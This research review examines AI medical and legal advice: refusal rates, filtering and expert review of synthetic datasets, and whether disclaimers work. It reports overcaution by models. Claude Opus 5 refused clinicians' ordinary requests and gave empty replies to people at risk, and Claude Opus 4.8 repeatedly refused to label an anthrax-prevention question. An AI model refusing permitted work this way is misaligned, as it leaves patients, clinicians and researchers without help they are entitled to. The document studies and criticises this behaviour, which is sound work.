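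A false alarm usually matters less when filtering a dataset before release than in a live chatbot, where it leaves someone without an answer. A developer who loses 49,000 good answers before release still has 931,000, and nobody was waiting for the lost ones. This favours a strict filter before release, provided that the losses don't fall mostly on a few subjects. A filter that reacts to drug names, for example, could remove much of a dataset's material on overdoses and leave a model trained on the rest worse at handling them.

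### How often current models refuse

Claude 2 refused about a quarter of the Amazon researchers' questions, counting refusals with and without a referral. Refusals are much rarer in tests of recent models, though those tests use different questions and definitions of refusal.

*HealMed* (2026) is a medical benchmark in nine languages that 23 physicians and other medical experts helped to build. It counted explicit refusals in 3,600 open-ended answers from each of four models. GPT-4o refused 0.44% of the time, GPT-5.4 0.06% (two questions) and o4-mini 0.03%, while Gemini-3-Flash never refused.

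In *MIRA*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) put 4,320 prompts in English and Chinese to five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and the models answered every one. The team had chosen low-risk questions, on subjects such as vaccines and osteoporosis, which a user would hope to have answered.

Refusals this rare can't be preventing many bad answers. GPT-4o refused none of the 400 English questions in HealMed, yet doctors in the study by Draelos and colleagues judged 13.5% of its answers unsafe. The two studies used different questions, but the gap is too wide for that to matter much. When a model is about to give a parent the wrong advice, it usually has no signal of the error that could trigger a refusal.

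### Whom the refusals affect

When current models do refuse, the request is often legitimate. *HealthBench-Psych* (Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 610 synthetic conversations about mental health from the general medical benchmark HealthBench. Eighteen models never refused. Claude Opus 5 refused ten times (1.6%) and Claude Fable 5 three times (0.5%), and both now have newer versions. The figures count only empty replies that the developer's system had marked as refusals, so they leave out any refusals that a model put into words.

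Six of Claude Opus 5's ten refusals were of requests written from a clinician's point of view:

- a psychiatrist asking for a template for an evaluation note
- a request to summarise a therapy session with a new mother
- a psychiatrist looking for recognised forms and rating scales for a trial of psilocybin, a hallucinogen, against depression
- a request to correct the grammar of a note about memory loss
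- a request to draft a reply to a patient with side effects from a stimulant
- a request to add definitions and warnings to a summary about combining an opioid with a sedative

The last of these was a request for more safety information, which was refused. Claude Fable 5 refused three requests, all about diseases that damage the brain, including questions about how common Alzheimer's disease is and how it works.

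The other four requests that Claude Opus 5 refused came from people asking about themselves. A 35-year-old single father with brief chest pains asked whether they were just stress or whether he should see a doctor. Earlier messages in the conversation had mentioned seeing a doctor, but the empty reply neither repeated that advice nor answered his question. Another person wanted to stop taking a drug that might have been clonazepam, a sedative that can cause serious withdrawal symptoms if stopped suddenly. A simple yes would have been dangerous, but the empty reply did nothing to discourage this person, who had already talked of throwing the pills away.

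A model can refuse even when nobody has asked it for advice. While selecting the conversations, Flathers and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 to label each one as relevant to mental health or not. It repeatedly refused to label a question about the best preventive treatment in an anthrax outbreak in rural Mongolia. It probably refused because anthrax is also a biological weapon, although the question was about protecting people from it.

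Such cases barely change benchmark averages. Leaving out the refused conversations raised Claude Opus 5's score only from 0.620 to 0.631, so a buyer comparing overall scores would hardly notice a problem that made the model useless for particular tasks.

### Differences by language, product and date

In HealMed, GPT-4o's refusals were concentrated in two languages. It refused 1.5% of the questions in Swahili and 2% of those in Zulu, which together accounted for 14 of its 16 refusals. It refused none in English, German, Spanish, Portuguese or Japanese. GPT-5.4's two refusals were in Portuguese and Japanese, so the pattern may not apply to newer models.

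More refusals would make sense in a language where a model's answers are worse. On average across ten models, not including GPT-4o, a model judge gave 22.5% of the Zulu answers a low safety score. But GPT-5.4's answers in Swahili, Zulu and Thai, taken together, were about as good as its answers in the other languages. If a model like that refused Zulu speakers more often, it would deprive them of good answers.

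Whether a chatbot refuses can also depend on the date, because companies change their products without notice. In *Comparing AI Chatbots to Live Practitioners of Homeopathy*, Doherty, Pracjek and colleagues (2026) entered notes from 100 cases into four free chatbots between May and August 2025 and asked for a homeopathic remedy. They recorded 17 refusals. Ten came from one chatbot, mostly on 17–18 June or 12–13 August. The other three chatbots refused only on 12 August, and one of them had answered the same case four days earlier. When asked why, it replied that it was following stricter medical guidelines, though a chatbot's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence.

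The researchers work for a foundation that promotes homeopathic training, and some people would prefer a chatbot to refuse all such requests. Their records are still useful evidence of inconsistency. The only case that the chatbots consistently refused was a sore throat with hoarseness, so refusals did not obviously depend on how serious the complaint was. Testing a chatbot's refusals one week may therefore be a poor way to predict its refusals the next. A company that relies on another developer's model would have to repeat the test regularly.

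### What a refusal costs people without a professional

A refusal is safest for someone who can easily see a doctor or lawyer, because they lose only a few minutes and probably get better advice. Someone who can't afford a lawyer, or who lives a day's journey from a clinic, may get no advice at all. In the cases Wu and colleagues studied, recommending nothing carried a higher risk of severe harm than following any of the models. Those cases were difficult enough for a doctor to consult a specialist, so refusing an everyday question would usually do less damage. Even so, developers can't assume that a refusal is harmless.

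Refusing is still better in some situations. A weak model that often gives dangerous answers in Zulu may do more harm by answering than by declining, and so may a model that gives an exact dose when the user can't name the drug. Even when it withholds the dose, the model can explain the danger, describe the symptoms that need urgent care and suggest a pharmacist or a free clinic. That would have helped the person with the unidentified pills more than an empty reply.

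Counting refusals also misses people who get less complete answers. Xu and colleagues asked each question in several ways, some with accurate medical terms and some in the less technical, less structured language of someone who knows little about health. All five models answered both versions, but their replies to the less technical versions left out more key information and offered fewer concrete next steps. Two medically trained reviewers found no factual errors in a sample of 230 replies, so a filter for false or harmful content would have had nothing to flag.

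The team then added an instruction to give everyone the same medical content, including warning signs and next steps, in suitable language, and not to refer people elsewhere without an explanation. This reduced the loss of information for most of the models, but only modestly. The largest reductions were about 8% for Claude and 6% for Qwen.

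## How much do accuracy checks and expert review find before release?

Safety filters sort answers by subject and wording, so developers must check accuracy separately to remove wrong doses or deadlines. They commonly use a model to judge the answers and ask a few experts to read a much smaller sample. For the medical dataset MIRIAD, this process probably removed about four fifths of the pairs that GPT-4 would have labelled bad, leaving about 200,000 of them in the dataset. More expert review might not have found the rest. In one experiment, physicians checking AI-drafted messages to patients missed two thirds of the drafts that contained errors.

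### Filtering ten million pairs

Zheng and colleagues built MIRIAD from 894,352 medical papers. A program cut each paper into passages of up to 1,000 tokens, and GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote three question-answer pairs from each passage. The pairs then went through two rounds of filtering.

| Step | What it removes | Pairs left |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | Nothing | 10,677,724 |
| Phrase filter and clean-up | Pairs that mention "the passage" or "the study", and a few blank or malformed entries | 5,821,948 |
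| Classifier | Pairs like those that GPT-4 labelled false or irrelevant | 4,487,542 |

The phrase filter made the larger cut, removing nearly 4.9 million pairs, but it did not test accuracy, so it kept false answers that didn't mention their source.

For the second round, the team had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs drawn at random from the unfiltered set. GPT-4 judged whether each answer was factually correct and whether the pair conveyed general medical knowledge rather than details of one study. The team then trained a smaller model, Mistral-7B, to predict these labels and ran it on all 5.8 million remaining pairs. Measured against GPT-4's labels, this classifier had 81.8% recall and 69.7% precision.

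These figures give an estimate of what the classifier missed. It removed about 1.33 million pairs. If all of them were bad, they made up 81.8% of the bad pairs, and the other 18.2%, about 297,000, are still in the dataset. That would be 6.6% of the pairs kept. But a precision of 69.7% means that only about 930,000 of the removed pairs were bad, which lowers the estimate:

missed pairs = removed pairs × precision × (1 − recall) ÷ recall = 1,334,000 × 0.697 × 0.182 ÷ 0.818 ≈ 207,000

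On this estimate, 4.6% of the kept pairs are bad, and the classifier also threw away about 400,000 good ones. Losing those good pairs matters little in a dataset this large.

"Bad" here means that GPT-4 labelled the pair as bad. Many of the 207,000 may be true but irrelevant, such as a pair about one study's statistical methods, and would harm nobody. But the estimate leaves out any false answers that GPT-4 labelled as good. Recall may also be lower than reported, because the labelled sample came from the unfiltered set. Many pairs in that set contained phrases such as "the study", which make irrelevance easy to detect, but the phrase filter removed those pairs before the classifier ran.

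The team offers both filtered versions. A developer who picks the larger one, with 5.8 million pairs, also gets the roughly 1.1 million that GPT-4 would have labelled bad.

### What the 88.6% figure measures

Five medical experts read 168 of MIRIAD's question-answer pairs, taken from 56 passages. They marked whether each pair was factual, medically relevant and grounded, meaning that everything in the answer came from the passage. The 88.6% that Zheng and colleagues report for factuality is the share of pairs on which the experts and GPT-4 gave the same verdict, not the share of answers that are true. If both had approved every pair, agreement would have been 100% however many answers were false.

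The experts and GPT-4 agreed on groundedness for 92.3% of pairs, but this is almost no evidence that GPT-4 can find an ungrounded answer. They agreed that 91.7% of pairs were grounded and 0.6% were ungrounded, which works out to 154 pairs and one pair. They disagreed about the other 13. So of the 14 pairs that either the experts or GPT-4 considered ungrounded, they agreed on only one.

The experts also disagreed with one another. All five read the same 15 pairs and were unanimous on relevance for 11, groundedness for nine and factuality for only seven. Unanimity among five people is hard to reach even if each rarely dissents. If each expert independently departed from the common view on 14% of pairs, all five would agree on about 47%, which matches the result for factuality. Fifteen pairs are too few for a precise figure, but the result suggests that one expert's verdict on a pair is far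 from conclusive.

A grounded answer can also be false. MIRIAD's sources include papers from 1970 and earlier, and an answer that faithfully repeats an outdated paper passes a groundedness check. Only the factuality check could catch the error, and it relied on what GPT-4 had learned in training.

### How much a small sample can show

If the experts had found no errors in the 168 pairs, that would show with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 1.8% of the dataset's pairs were wrong. If a share *p* of the dataset is wrong, the chance that a random sample of *n* pairs contains no wrong ones is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 168 pairs, this chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 1.8%. A common shortcut, the rule of three, puts the limit at about 3 ÷ *n*.

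The table applies this to the 4,487,542 pairs that MIRIAD's developers kept, assuming that an expert takes two minutes to read each one.

| Pairs read, all sound | Upper limit on the error rate | Wrong pairs still possible | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 219,000 | 2 hours |
| 168 | 1.8% | 79,000 | 6 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 4,500 | 100 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 450 | 1,000 hours |

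Reading every pair would take about 150,000 hours, or more than 80 years of full-time work for one person. Many projects could review a sample of 3,000 pairs, but that sample could miss a potentially fatal error that occurs once in 10,000 pairs.

The real limits are higher than these. The 168 pairs came three to a passage, and a garbled passage can cause errors in all three, so they provide less information than 168 unrelated pairs would. The calculation also assumes that the experts recognise every error. If they catch only a third, finding no errors in 168 pairs gives a limit of about 5.3%, and a limit of 0.1% requires finding none in 9,000 pairs.

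### What model judges find

A model judge can check every pair in a dataset of millions, but it misses many errors. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues had Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemma-4-31B check 200 items from each dataset in their MeditronFO corpus. The judges flagged between 9.7% and 12.2% of the items but found only three of six factual errors and one of four hallucinations (invented statements). Ten cases are too few for a reliable rate.

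A judge usually does better when it has a text to compare with the answer. *MedHal* (Lamarche, Mehenni and colleagues, 2025) provides 828,974 true and false medical statements for training and testing such judges. About two thirds come with a clinical text that shows whether the statement is true. For the rest, which were made from exam questions, the judge has to rely on general medical knowledge.

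Two doctoral students in medical fields checked the true-or-false labels on four kinds of statements, 100 of each. Both accepted every label on statements that summarised a source text. One accepted 78% of the labels on general-knowledge statements, and the other accepted 90%. Many of the disputed statements were true in a narrow context but false as general claims.

A developer who tests a judge only on planted errors may overestimate how well it detects the errors that models make on their own. The best judge that Lamarche and colleagues trained had a macro-F1 score of 0.90 on their own test. It scored 0.98 on clinical notes in which medical students had inserted errors, but only 0.64 and 0.69 on two sets of summaries containing errors made by models.

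A judge can also appear to improve because it flags more answers of every kind. Zheng and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B to tell true medical answers from hallucinated ones, with and without three retrieved question-answer pairs from MIRIAD. The pairs raised its F1 score from 0.46 to 0.68, but its accuracy only from 63.5% to 66.6%. If half of the answers were hallucinated, these figures imply that the model caught 31% of them without the pairs and 73% with them, but that the share of true answers it wrongly flagged also rose, from 4% to 39%. This could still be a good trade for filtering a large dataset, but the F1 score alone doesn't show the increase in wrongly flagged answers.

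The wording of the judge's instructions can matter more than any of this. *One note in three* (2026) describes an audit of 565 clinical notes drafted by AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and write it up. A panel of two models reviewed thousands of possible errors that earlier checks had flagged. Changing only the review instruction raised the share the panel confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. A claim that 95% of a dataset "passed review by a model judge" therefore means little unless the developer also publishes the instruction.

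### Missing information

Omissions made up most of the severe medical errors in the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, and model judges are especially bad at finding them. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. They took clinical notes that matched the transcript of a consultation and made flawed copies, each with one fact removed, added or altered. A judge then scored the flawed and intact versions separately. A judge that guessed would give the flawed version the lower score half the time.

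The team tried eight judge designs, which differed in what the judge had to check, how it answered and how often the team asked. The judges scored the flawed note lower than the intact copy in 79% to 94% of cases when something had been added or altered, but in only 50% to 63% when something was missing. In real use a judge gets one note without an intact copy, and none of the eight designs could then usefully tell notes with omissions from complete ones. Rewording the prompt mostly changed how many notes the judge flagged, not how well it picked out the flawed ones.

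Splitting the task into steps helped more. One program first listed the facts established in the transcript, then checked the note for each fact in turn. It caught 24.6% of the omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of complete notes. A single prompt with the same two steps caught 36.9% of the omissions but wrongly flagged 6.2% of complete notes.

The lead author works for a company that evaluates AI output, but the company's own judge was among those that did badly. The main tests ran with the judge model's reasoning switched off to save time and money. A judge from another model family, which could not run without reasoning, detected omissions somewhat better, but it still detected added or altered facts much better than omissions.

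The two-step method is harder to apply to question-answer pairs because no source passage lists everything that a particular patient needs to hear. With grounded generation, a developer can list the facts in the passage and check whether the answer includes the important ones, but a text on swallowed coins may not mention that the object could be a battery. An expert would have to list the necessary points for each common kind of question so that the judge could check for them.

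Legal answers have the same problem. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper about reliance on legal AI, points out that a lawyer can catch a fabricated citation by looking it up, but can find a missing precedent only by redoing the research. A missing contract term can also be expensive. Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025), in *Better Call CLAUSE*, cite a dispute in which the lack of one waiver of damages led to a liability of $14.5 million, more than twenty times the contractor's fee.

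### Other ways to use experts

Instead of reading finished pairs, experts can improve the instructions that produce them. Before generating the final MeditronFO data, Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues showed four clinicians the draft prompts with sample questions and asked them to rewrite the prompts. The clinicians found several faults:

- An instruction to avoid "outdated" treatments could exclude the best option available in a poor region, so they narrowed it.
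- The prompts did not ask for enough detail about the patient's circumstances or how the disease had progressed.
- The prompts required questions to be evidence-based, although this makes sense only for answers.
- Some of the guidelines were of low quality, and some of the wording assumed an American setting.

These changes affected all 340,000 or so synthetic pairs. The team doesn't report how much they reduced the error rate, however.

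One clinician also audited 60 items from an earlier version and rejected ten. With so few items, the true rejection rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 9% to 28%. The audit still revealed faults that the developers could correct throughout the corpus. For instance, some answers broke off in the middle, and the team generated them again.

The audit also led the team to discard multiple-choice questions if none of gpt-oss-120b's eight answers matched the original key. This removed about 8% of the multiple-choice items. The test is weak, because random guessing on a four-option question would match the key at least once in eight attempts 90% of the time. The same model also wrote the key for the synthetic questions, so an error it makes consistently will pass.

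Other teams have used experts to test whether synthetic text looks real. In *LusoClin*, Lopes and Félix (2026) generated clinical notes in European Portuguese and asked doctors and medical students to say whether each note was real or synthetic. For the 71 notes that two people assessed, agreement was no better than chance. Where the two agreed, they called 32 of 35 synthetic notes synthetic, but also four of six real ones, so they may have tended to judge any note synthetic.

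Even a successful realism test would not show that the text was true. Some assessors mentioned medical errors or missing information when explaining their verdicts, but the team's later corrections mainly dealt with Brazilian expressions and missing accents, and left the clinical content unchanged. For question-answer pairs, realism could even be a disadvantage, because a realistic false answer is easier to mistake for a professional's.

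In law, Roy Choudhury and colleagues had models insert contradictions and omissions into more than 7,500 contracts, to test whether other models could find them. A legal expert confirmed that the categories of error were realistic, a role that resembles the prompt review for MeditronFO. Three specialists in language processing then checked 13,275 individual changes and accepted 98.58%, with almost perfect agreement.

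The specialists' agreement was far higher than the MIRIAD medical experts', probably because they were asked an easier question. Someone without legal training can often see that two clauses conflict, but deciding whether a clause breaks a statute is a lawyer's job, so the specialists' approval is much weaker evidence on that point. Roy Choudhury and colleagues did not have a lawyer check the individual changes, so we can't tell from their dataset how much lawyers would have found.

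### Professionals checking AI drafts

Developers may hope that a clinician or lawyer will catch the remaining errors before an answer reaches a patient or client. Biro and colleagues tested this in an experiment published in 2025. According to the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, which they edited before "sending". Four of the drafts contained errors.

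On average, the physicians failed to correct two thirds of the faulty drafts. Only one physician corrected all four, and for each faulty draft, at least 13 of the 20 missed the problem. Afterwards, 90% of the physicians agreed the drafts were trustworthy and 75% agreed they were safe to use. Fox and colleagues note that the physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors, unlike the model judges. The experiment was small, and the physicians were answering messages rather than auditing a dataset. People whose only task is to look for errors might find more.

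Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output, can affect even experienced specialists. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms alongside an AI's ratings, 12 of which the researchers had made wrong. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) reports that when the AI's rating was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% for inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% for very experienced readers.

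Withholding suspect output prevents some errors but causes others. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports a randomised study of clinicians' treatment decisions. Clinicians who saw inaccurate AI predictions decided less accurately than clinicians working alone. Hiding those predictions restored some of the lost accuracy but made clinicians more likely to undertreat patients who needed help. They may have taken the absence of a prediction as reassurance.

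Automation bias can be weaker than this. In a trial described in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists made 5,264 readings with an AI's help, and the AI was wrong in 120 of them. Only 12 readings met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error, though this count probably leaves out cases that the pathologist would have got wrong anyway. The pathologists could also look at the tissue themselves, whereas a reviewer of a synthetic question-answer pair has no patient to examine and often no source text.

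The evidence on lawyers' checks comes mainly from court cases. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) identifies more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations, submitted by lawyers and by people representing themselves. The number has grown each year despite court sanctions. These filings show that many fabrications get past the people who file them, but not what share lawyers catch, because nobody counts the ones removed before filing. Judges can miss them too. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes a case in which neither the filing lawyer nor the trial court caught invented precedents. The court relied on them in its order, which an appeal court later set aside.

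Misdescribed cases are harder to spot than invented ones. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a public defender describes asking commercial legal AI tools whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence. Such tools might give a plausible answer and cite a real case that doesn't support it. A lawyer who checks only that the case exists would approve the answer.

Automated citation checkers are improving, but a person still needs to sort their results. Liu and colleagues inserted errors into 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs. GPT-5, running as a multi-step agent, had a recall of 84.4% but an F1 score of only 55.0%. These figures imply a precision of about 41%, so more than half of its warnings would be false alarms. A developer filtering a dataset could tolerate that, because they can discard a suspect pair and generate another, but a lawyer with a deadline would find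 it tiresome.

### Where expert time finds most

Reading finished pairs and deleting the bad ones is probably the least productive use of experts. In 100 hours, they could read 3,000 of the pairs that MIRIAD's developers kept, of which about 140 would be bad by GPT-4's standard. If the experts caught a third of these, as the physicians did, they would remove fewer than 50 of the roughly 207,000 bad pairs in the dataset.

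Experts can remove far more by looking for faults that recur. A fault that affects 5% of pairs has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a random sample of 60, which takes two hours to read. Correcting the cause of such a fault would repair about 17,000 of MeditronFO's roughly 340,000 synthetic pairs. MIRIAD's developers similarly read 400 unusually long sentences from the source papers. The share of irrelevant text rose from 15% among the shortest of these to 67% among the longest, so they excluded all sentences longer than 400 tokens.

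The best first use of expert time is therefore to revise the prompts and source list, read a small random sample, correct the causes of any faults and repeat. This conclusion rests on arithmetic and a few examples, since none of these teams compared the approaches directly. It also depends on experts recognising the faults and developers being able to change what causes them.

Small samples will miss rare errors, including some of the most dangerous. Experts can look for these errors by concentrating on subjects where a mistake could kill someone or lose them a case, such as drug doses, advice about infants and filing deadlines. For each subject, they can list the points an answer must include for a model judge to check. They can then read the answers that the judge passes, because the developer can discard the ones it flags.

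A developer still needs a random sample of the finished dataset to estimate the remaining error rate, and should mix in known errors to measure how many the reviewers catch. If reviewers catch 60 of 100 planted errors and find 12 real ones in 3,000 sampled pairs, the best estimate is that the sample contains 20 real errors, or about 0.7%. The true figure is probably higher, because planted errors tend to be easier to find than the ones models make.

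## Do "not professional advice" notices work on readers and in law?

Expert review leaves some errors in any large dataset, so developers also rely on notices, meaning disclaimers and referrals to a professional. Current models usually give referrals but seldom disclaimers. In experiments, notices sometimes prompted people to contact a professional but did not reliably help them tell bad advice from good. In US law, a notice can help defend against a claim of deception, but it doesn't permit anyone to practise medicine or law without a licence.

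### How often models give notices

Two studies of medical answers appear to contradict each other. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, found disclaimers in 26.3% of answers from a model released in 2022 but in 0.97% of those from models released in 2025. Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues (2026), in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, found that 97% of 908 answers advised the patient to see a medical professional.

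The main explanation is that the two teams counted different things. Sharma and colleagues searched for statements such as "I am an AI" or "I am not qualified to give medical advice", and deliberately ignored suggestions to consult a physician. Reis and colleagues scored disclaimers and referrals on a single five-point scale. Its lowest two levels are no notice and a general disclaimer, followed by three grades of referral: see a doctor if the symptoms persist, see a doctor, and see a doctor urgently. They gave each answer only the highest grade that applied, so an answer with both a disclaimer and a referral counted as a referral.

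Both results can be true of the same model. Grok 3 gave no disclaimers in the first study, but 89% of its answers in the second study contained a plain or urgent referral.

The questions also differed. The first study used 500 common health searches, including questions about drug interactions and test results. The second used 227 messages patients had sent to online doctors about undiagnosed symptoms. These messages more obviously call for a referral.

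The decline in disclaimers is also less certain than it appears from the two percentages. Sharma and colleagues tested every model in early 2025 and grouped the results by release year. The 2022 figure comes from one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which gave disclaimers in 80.7% of its answers on mental health but only 0.3% of those on medication safety. The averages for the years in between, 12.4% and 7.5%, still support a steady fall for written questions. For medical images, the reported fall to 1.05% is doubtful. The rates given for the four 2025 models average about 10%, because Gemini 2.0 Flash still included disclaimers in 69% of its answers about chest X-rays and about a quarter of those about mammograms and skin.

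The newer *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) counted both kinds of notice in the same answers. Researchers wrote 19 mental health cases, each from the viewpoints of a clinician, a relative and the person affected. They asked 41 models for recommendations and collected 35,055 answers.

| Study | Questions | Answers with a disclaimer | Answers with a referral |
|---|---|---|---|
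| Sharma and colleagues | 500 common health searches | 26.3% (2022 model) to 0.97% (2025 models) | Not counted |
| Reis and colleagues | 227 patients' messages about undiagnosed symptoms | Not counted separately | 97% |
| Flathers and colleagues | 19 invented mental health cases | 11% | 85% |

The models varied widely around the 11% average. Twenty-one of the 41 gave disclaimers in fewer than 2% of their answers, while Qwen 3.5 Plus gave them in 91%. The referral figure may be somewhat too high because it comes from a model judge. In a sample that people also checked, the judge marked 85% of answers as containing referrals, and the people marked 74%.

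Models also referred people to a professional less often when questions were written from a clinician's perspective. They did so in 66% of answers to clinicians, compared with 95% for patients and relatives. This is sensible in a conversation with a psychiatrist, who doesn't need to be told that psychiatric care might help. It could be a problem in synthetic data, because developers often describe cases in clinical language or tell the generating model to act as a physician, and the answers may then contain fewer referrals than the same model would give a patient. Flathers and colleagues did not test such prompts.

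All three teams queried the models through APIs, so they did not count the fixed notices that many apps display around a chat. Because developers usually generate datasets the same way, these figures are a better guide to synthetic answers than to what app users see.

### Whether notices appear when answers are dangerous

A notice would be most useful on answers that are likely to do harm. Models do vary their referrals with the patient's symptoms. In the study by Reis and colleagues, 156 of the 160 answers to high-urgency messages contained a plain or urgent referral. But three of the four models also referred most low-urgency patients to a doctor. Patients therefore learn little from a plain referral about how serious their problem is, although they learn more from an urgent one. The team did not check whether the rest of each answer was correct.

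Whether an answer carries a disclaimer can be almost unrelated to whether it is harmful. Knebel, Priglinger and Schworm (2025), in *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies*, entered ten descriptions of eye problems into the free versions of both chatbots, five times each. They judged 50% of ChatGPT-4o's answers and 38% of DeepSeek R1's potentially harmful. Among DeepSeek's answers to four of the descriptions, some of the potentially harmful ones had disclaimers and some did not, and the same was true of the others.

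| Eye problem | Potentially harmful answers | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| Stye | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Dry eye | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Sudden double vision | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Damage to the surface of the cornea | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

A reader who took DeepSeek's disclaimers as a warning sign would have worried about its answers on dry eye and trusted those on double vision. ChatGPT-4o showed a weak tendency to give fewer disclaimers on the problems that drew more harmful answers. Ten problems are too few to establish a general pattern, and the researchers judged harm themselves.

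Chatbots can also drop notices on tasks they do badly. In *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave ten chatbots 25 written questions about low back pain and five cases with scans. Experts judged 88.4% of the written recommendations accurate, but the chatbots averaged only 1.70 out of 4 for diagnosis on the three cases that relied on scans alone. Notices appeared in 82.8% of the written answers and 28% of the answers about scans. Four chatbots, including Claude 4.5 Sonnet and the paid version of ChatGPT 5, gave no notice on any scan.

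Zhang and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that developers' safety training relies mostly on text, so an image of a spine doesn't trigger the caution that the word "spine" would. The format may also have contributed, since three of the five cases required a radiology report, and radiologists don't normally end their reports by advising the reader to see a doctor. The researchers chose the five cases to be difficult and counted referrals together with disclaimers, so the 82.8% does not contradict the much lower figures from Sharma and colleagues.

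### Whether readers act on notices

The clearest evidence that a notice can help comes from an experiment reported in *Mitigating Patient and Consumer Safety Risks When Using Conversational Assistants* (Bickmore, Ólafsson and O'Leary, 2021). In it, 32 people each read four questions about medicines aloud to simulated voice assistants. Every reply contained advice that would be harmful in the situation described, such as suggesting aspirin and similar painkillers to someone taking a blood thinner. Half the replies ended with a statement that the information was "not an alternative to medical advice from a doctor".

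Participants said they would contact a health professional in 19 of the 64 trials with the disclaimer (30%) and in 4 of the 64 without it (6%). That is a large difference for one sentence, but people still chose to do something else in about 70% of the trials with the disclaimer. Across all 128 trials, they said they would follow the harmful advice 54 times. Bickmore and colleagues report that the disclaimer made people more likely to contact a professional, but don't report that it made them less likely to follow the advice.

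Before answering, each assistant repeated the question, either correctly or in a garbled form, and this did affect whether people followed the advice. Participants would have followed it in 33 of 64 trials after a correct repetition and 21 of 64 after a garbled one. The garbled repetition gave them a reason to doubt that particular answer, whereas the disclaimer was the same for every question. However, the correct repetition made people more confident in advice that was just as harmful.

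A good notice should make people more careful with bad advice without putting them off good advice. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) reports a preregistered experiment with 400 people that measured this directly. Participants answered a question alone, read advice from GPT-4o, then answered again. The researchers arranged for the advice to be right half the time. They looked at cases where the advice differed from a person's first answer, and calculated:

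appropriate reliance ratio = share of good advice followed ÷ share of bad advice followed

A ratio of 1 means people followed bad advice as often as good. A notice that makes people equally wary of all advice lowers the shares of both good and bad advice they follow, and may leave the ratio unchanged.

Some participants saw a fixed reminder to "verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem". On questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, this reminder significantly improved the ratio, while the other two interventions, highlighting uncertain words and leaving the final answer for the reader to work out, did not. But the reminder did not significantly change how many questions people got right. When participants estimated the number of objects in a picture, it made them move less towards the model's figure but did not make their estimates more accurate.

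A review, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), describes the same experiment less favourably, emphasising that the interventions generally failed to improve appropriate reliance and that participants in some conditions became more confident after making a poor decision. The LSAT questions tested logic rather than knowledge of law, and participants had only a small bonus at stake. The result is encouraging but far from proof that a disclaimer protects patients or clients.

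Making the notice more prominent may not help much. In *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), 52 people gave 378 ratings of short passages about finance, health and AI. Each passage had either no disclaimer, a disclaimer in small text at the end, one in bold at the end, or a banner at the top. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how much the disclaimer had influenced them.

| Disclaimer | Average reported influence |
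|---|---|
| None | 3.12 |
| Small text at the end | 3.23 |
| Banner at the top | 3.26 |
| Bold text at the end | 3.40 |

The differences were not statistically significant. The first row also shows a problem with the measure, because people reported a moderate influence from a disclaimer that wasn't there. Todkar argues that a disclaimer can backfire by making an AI system seem honest, but the evidence is participants' comments. One wrote that the AI seemed aware of its limitations and that this increased their confidence in it.

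*Always Check Important Information!* (Henestrosa and Kimmerle, 2025) reports three experiments on AI-written scientific information. In one, a basic disclaimer made no difference. Notices that described either AI's limitations or its strengths raised the text's credibility. A longer and franker notice might therefore increase readers' trust, although the texts tested were not personal advice.

The content of an answer seems to matter more than any notice attached to it. Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, showed 115 people 15 chatbot replies about five common health problems. The share of people who would seek a second opinion ranged from 50% to 89% for the seven replies with a disclaimer, and varied about as widely for those without one. The 89% was for a reply that said heartburn "is never dangerous" and told the user to ignore it. Most participants recognised this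 as wrong, so they probably had reason to seek a second opinion even without the disclaimer. The researchers did not vary the disclaimer independently of the advice, so their results can't isolate its effect.

Even a direct instruction to distrust AI has had little effect. *Interacting with fallible AI* describes four experiments in which some participants were told to be sceptical and check every piece of AI advice. The instruction improved performance in only one. It may not have given people any new way to find the errors, and most disclaimers have the same weakness.

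These experiments measured first impressions or answers to hypothetical questions, but notices probably become less effective as people see them more often. Some participants who heard the voice assistants said they would stop taking a disclaimer seriously if it followed every reply. Patients could likewise stop taking referrals seriously if 95% of answers include one, and a referral doesn't help someone who has no professional to see.

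### Putting notices into synthetic answers

If a developer adds a notice to every answer in a dataset, rather than to the dataset card, the notice stays with each answer when someone copies the answer to a website or a retrieval system finds it. A model fine-tuned on the data may also learn to give notices. The notices would also help the answers meet AILuminate's rule on specialised advice.

Readers are most likely to ignore a notice that appears in identical words at the end of a million answers. Anyone can also remove it easily, including a website that wants to pass the answers off as a doctor's.

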